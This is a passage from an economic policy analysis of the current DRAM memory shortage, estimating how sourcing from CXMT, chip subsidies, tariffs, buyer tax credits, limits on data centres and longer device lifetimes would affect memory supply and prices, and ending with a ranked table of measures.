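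That danger looks small while memory is scarce. CXMT raised about $10 billion on the Shanghai stock exchange in July and is very profitable, so it doesn't need Apple's money to expand. The danger looks greater in the next glut, when a state-backed company could keep building while its private rivals lost money or failed, as Qimonda and Elpida did.

Shoppers would gain little directly from Apple's plan. If Apple sells 50 million iPhones a year in China with 12 gigabytes of memory each, it needs 600 million gigabytes, about 13% of CXMT's output and 1% of the world's. The plan would not add supply, because Chinese phone makers that lost CXMT's chips would want the ones Apple stopped buying from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. Apple might not get CXMT's chips, because Chinese phone makers get priority, according to Zafar (2026), in *Apple's Bid to Source Memory From China's CXMT May Collapse*.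 It might not save money either, as the senators cite analysis that CXMT sometimes charges more than its competitors.

CXMT's expansion matters more to prices. If its capacity is 500,000 wafers a month in 2028 and that is 15% of the world total, the total will be about 3.3 million. If tighter controls on equipment held CXMT at 350,000, the total would be 4.5% lower, and DRAM would cost about 10% more at a price elasticity of demand of −0.5, or 26% more at −0.2. These are upper estimates, because CXMT gets fewer good chips from a wafer than its rivals and can buy some of its tools from Chinese suppliers.

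The extra chips would help buyers elsewhere even if CXMT exported none, because Chinese companies would need less Korean and American memory, leaving more for everyone else. Laila Khawaja of the research firm Gavekal Technologies expects Chinese suppliers' gains at home to affect world prices in this way. A ban on American purchases of CXMT's chips would therefore do less harm to shoppers than tighter limits on the equipment CXMT can buy.

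### Subsidies for factories

Faster payment of the CHIPS Act grants in Khanna's letter would add little to the supply of memory for phones and laptops. SK hynix's $458 million is for a plant in Indiana that will package HBM, and Samsung's $4.74 billion is for factories in Texas that will make logic chips such as processors.

The CHIPS Act also created a tax credit, called 48D after its section of the tax code. It covers 35% of what a company invests in an American chip factory, up from 25% before 2026, but construction has to begin by the end of 2026. SEMI wants the administration to work with Congress to extend the credit beyond 2026, and to revise its regulations so that suppliers of materials and components are eligible.

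The credit makes building a factory less risky. The $20 billion factory in the earlier example earns $6 billion in a good year and $1 billion in an ordinary one, so it needs two good years in ten to recover its cost. With a 35% credit, the factory costs the company $13 billion and needs only one good year. A company that fears a glut might build a factory it would otherwise have postponed.

Some of the credit would go to factories that companies would build anyway. Micron plans to spend $250 billion in New York, Idaho and Virginia, and eventually to make 40% of its DRAM in the United States. If all that spending qualified, the credit would be worth $87.5 billion to a company that is already earning record profits. At Micron's present market share, 40% of its output would be about 8% of the world's DRAM. But world supply would grow by that much only if the credit didn't lead Micron to build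 less in Asia.

An extension would mainly help prevent a later shortage. Deloitte estimates that a memory factory takes three to five years to reach full output, so one started in 2027 would get there between 2030 and 2032. Subsidies might do more good in a slump, when makers stop building, than in a boom, when they have plenty of cash.

### Tariffs on chips

Tariffs make it harder to lower memory prices, at least until new American factories open. In January 2026 the United States put a 25% tariff on some advanced AI chips, with exemptions that included chips for American data centres. Lutnick warned memory makers that month that they could face a 100% tariff if they didn't build in America. A tariff on memory with a similar exemption for data centres would raise costs for device makers but not for the hyperscalers that outbid them.

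Suppose American buyers take 40% of the world's memory, everyone responds to price in the same way, and supply is fixed. A 25% US tariff without exemptions would raise what Americans pay by about 15% and lower the price in other countries by about 8%, because sellers would divert some chips there.

Most phones and laptops enter the United States with their memory already installed. A tariff on chips imported separately would not apply to them, but would raise costs for companies that assemble computers in America. The threat of a tariff may persuade a foreign company to build a chip factory in America, but that factory would take as long to open as a subsidised one.

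### Tax credits for buyers

If manufacturers can't get the memory to make more devices, the tax credits or deductions that SEMI suggests for electronics buyers would mostly raise prices.

Suppose there is enough memory for 100 laptops. At $800 each, better-off households buy 90 and poor households buy 10. Better-off households buy one fewer laptop for every $10 added to what they pay. Poor households, a much smaller group of buyers, buy one fewer for every $50.

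| | No aid | $100 credit for everyone | $300 credit for poor households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop price | $800 | $900 | $850 |
| Cost to a better-off household | $800 | $800 | $850 |
| Cost to a poor household | $800 | $800 | $550 |
| Laptops for better-off households | 90 | 90 | 85 |
| Laptops for poor households | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Cost to the government | $0 | $10,000 | $4,500 |

A $100 credit makes everyone willing to pay $100 more, so buyers bid up the price of the same 100 laptops by $100. The government's $10,000 goes to sellers, and the same households get the laptops. Memory makers would probably collect most of the money, because laptop makers would use it to bid against one another for chips.

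A credit only for poor households gets five more of them a laptop at less than half the cost to the government. But five better-off households go without, the other 85 pay $50 more, and sellers still earn an extra $5,000.

In practice, supply is not completely fixed. Higher device prices would let manufacturers outbid data centres for some memory, though hyperscalers would give up little of it. A credit in one country would also attract devices from others, so Americans would keep more of an American credit than the example suggests, but people elsewhere would have fewer devices to buy.

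The form of the aid also matters, because a tax deduction is worth most to people with high tax rates and nothing to those who owe no income tax. Even a credit that the government pays in full may not arrive until after the household files its tax return, which is too late for a family that can't afford to buy the laptop first. A voucher used at the shop would work better. Schools could also buy laptops and lend them to pupils who have none at home. If schools and families could spend the money on refurbished devices, they would add less to the demand for new memory.

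### Reducing demand

Limits on new data centres would reduce demand from the largest buyers of memory. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium in December 2025, though mainly over jobs, electricity and the power of technology companies. If data centres buy 60% of all memory and half of that goes to the United States, a limit that cut American data centres' purchases by 20% would free 6% of the world's memory. If companies moved half the lost capacity abroad, the limit would free 3%, which would lower prices by about 6% at an elasticity of demand of −0.5 or 14% at −0.2.

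A limit on new data centres would take time to work, because companies install servers near the end of construction and a government would probably exempt buildings already under way. Hyperscalers would still have to pay for the memory in their long-term agreements. The country would also lose whatever the unbuilt data centres would have produced, which could be worth far more than the saving on phones and laptops.

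AI systems could also use less memory. A language model stores what it has learned as billions of numbers. A model with 70 billion of them needs 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but only 35 if engineers round each one to 4 bits, usually with some loss of accuracy. Methods such as TurboQuant can save more, although people may use AI more if it becomes cheaper. Government research grants would probably add little, because memory already costs cloud companies so much that they have a strong reason to use less of it.

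Households can save memory by keeping their devices longer. If people kept phones and PCs 10% longer, they would buy about 9% fewer each year. Consumer devices use perhaps 30% of all DRAM, so that would free almost 3% of the world's supply. Many people are already delaying purchases because of high prices. Others are choosing the older DDR4, and manufacturers have restarted production of motherboards for it, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix, Samsung, Micron among semiconductor industry group lobbying against government intervention*. These boards let people repair old computers without buying new memory.

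Repair laws work slowly. Since June 2025 the European Union has required phone makers to supply spare parts for seven years after they stop selling a model, and software updates for at least five. The rules cover only phones put on the EU market since then, and most of those still work well, so the main benefit will come later. Longer free support for old software could help sooner. When Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10, many working PCs didn't meet the official requirements for Windows 11.

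### Which measures could help soonest

The table ranks the measures by how quickly and how much they could help ordinary buyers during the present shortage. The order is a rough judgement that leaves out the security risks of Chinese memory and the value of any AI services people would lose.

| Measure | First effect | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Aid for poor households and schools | Within months | Large for those who receive it, but no extra memory |
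| 2. Longer use of devices | Within months; years for repair laws | Frees about 3% of DRAM if devices last 10% longer |
| 3. No new limits on CXMT's equipment | 2027–28 | Up to 4.5% of the world's DRAM wafers |
| 4. Limits on American data centres | One to two years | Frees 3–6% of memory if they buy 20% less |
| 5. Research on AI that needs less memory | Uncertain | Small, because companies already do this |
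| 6. American purchases from CXMT | Within a year | Moves about 1% of DRAM between buyers |
| 7. Extension of 48D | About 2030 | About 3% of DRAM wafers for each extra factory that makes 100,000 a month |
| 8. Tax credit for every buyer | Within months | Mostly higher prices |
| 9. Tariff on memory | At once | Higher prices in the United States |

The 48D credit ranks low only because the factories it supports would open so late. If AI demand keeps growing into the 2030s, the credit could add more memory than any other measure in the table.
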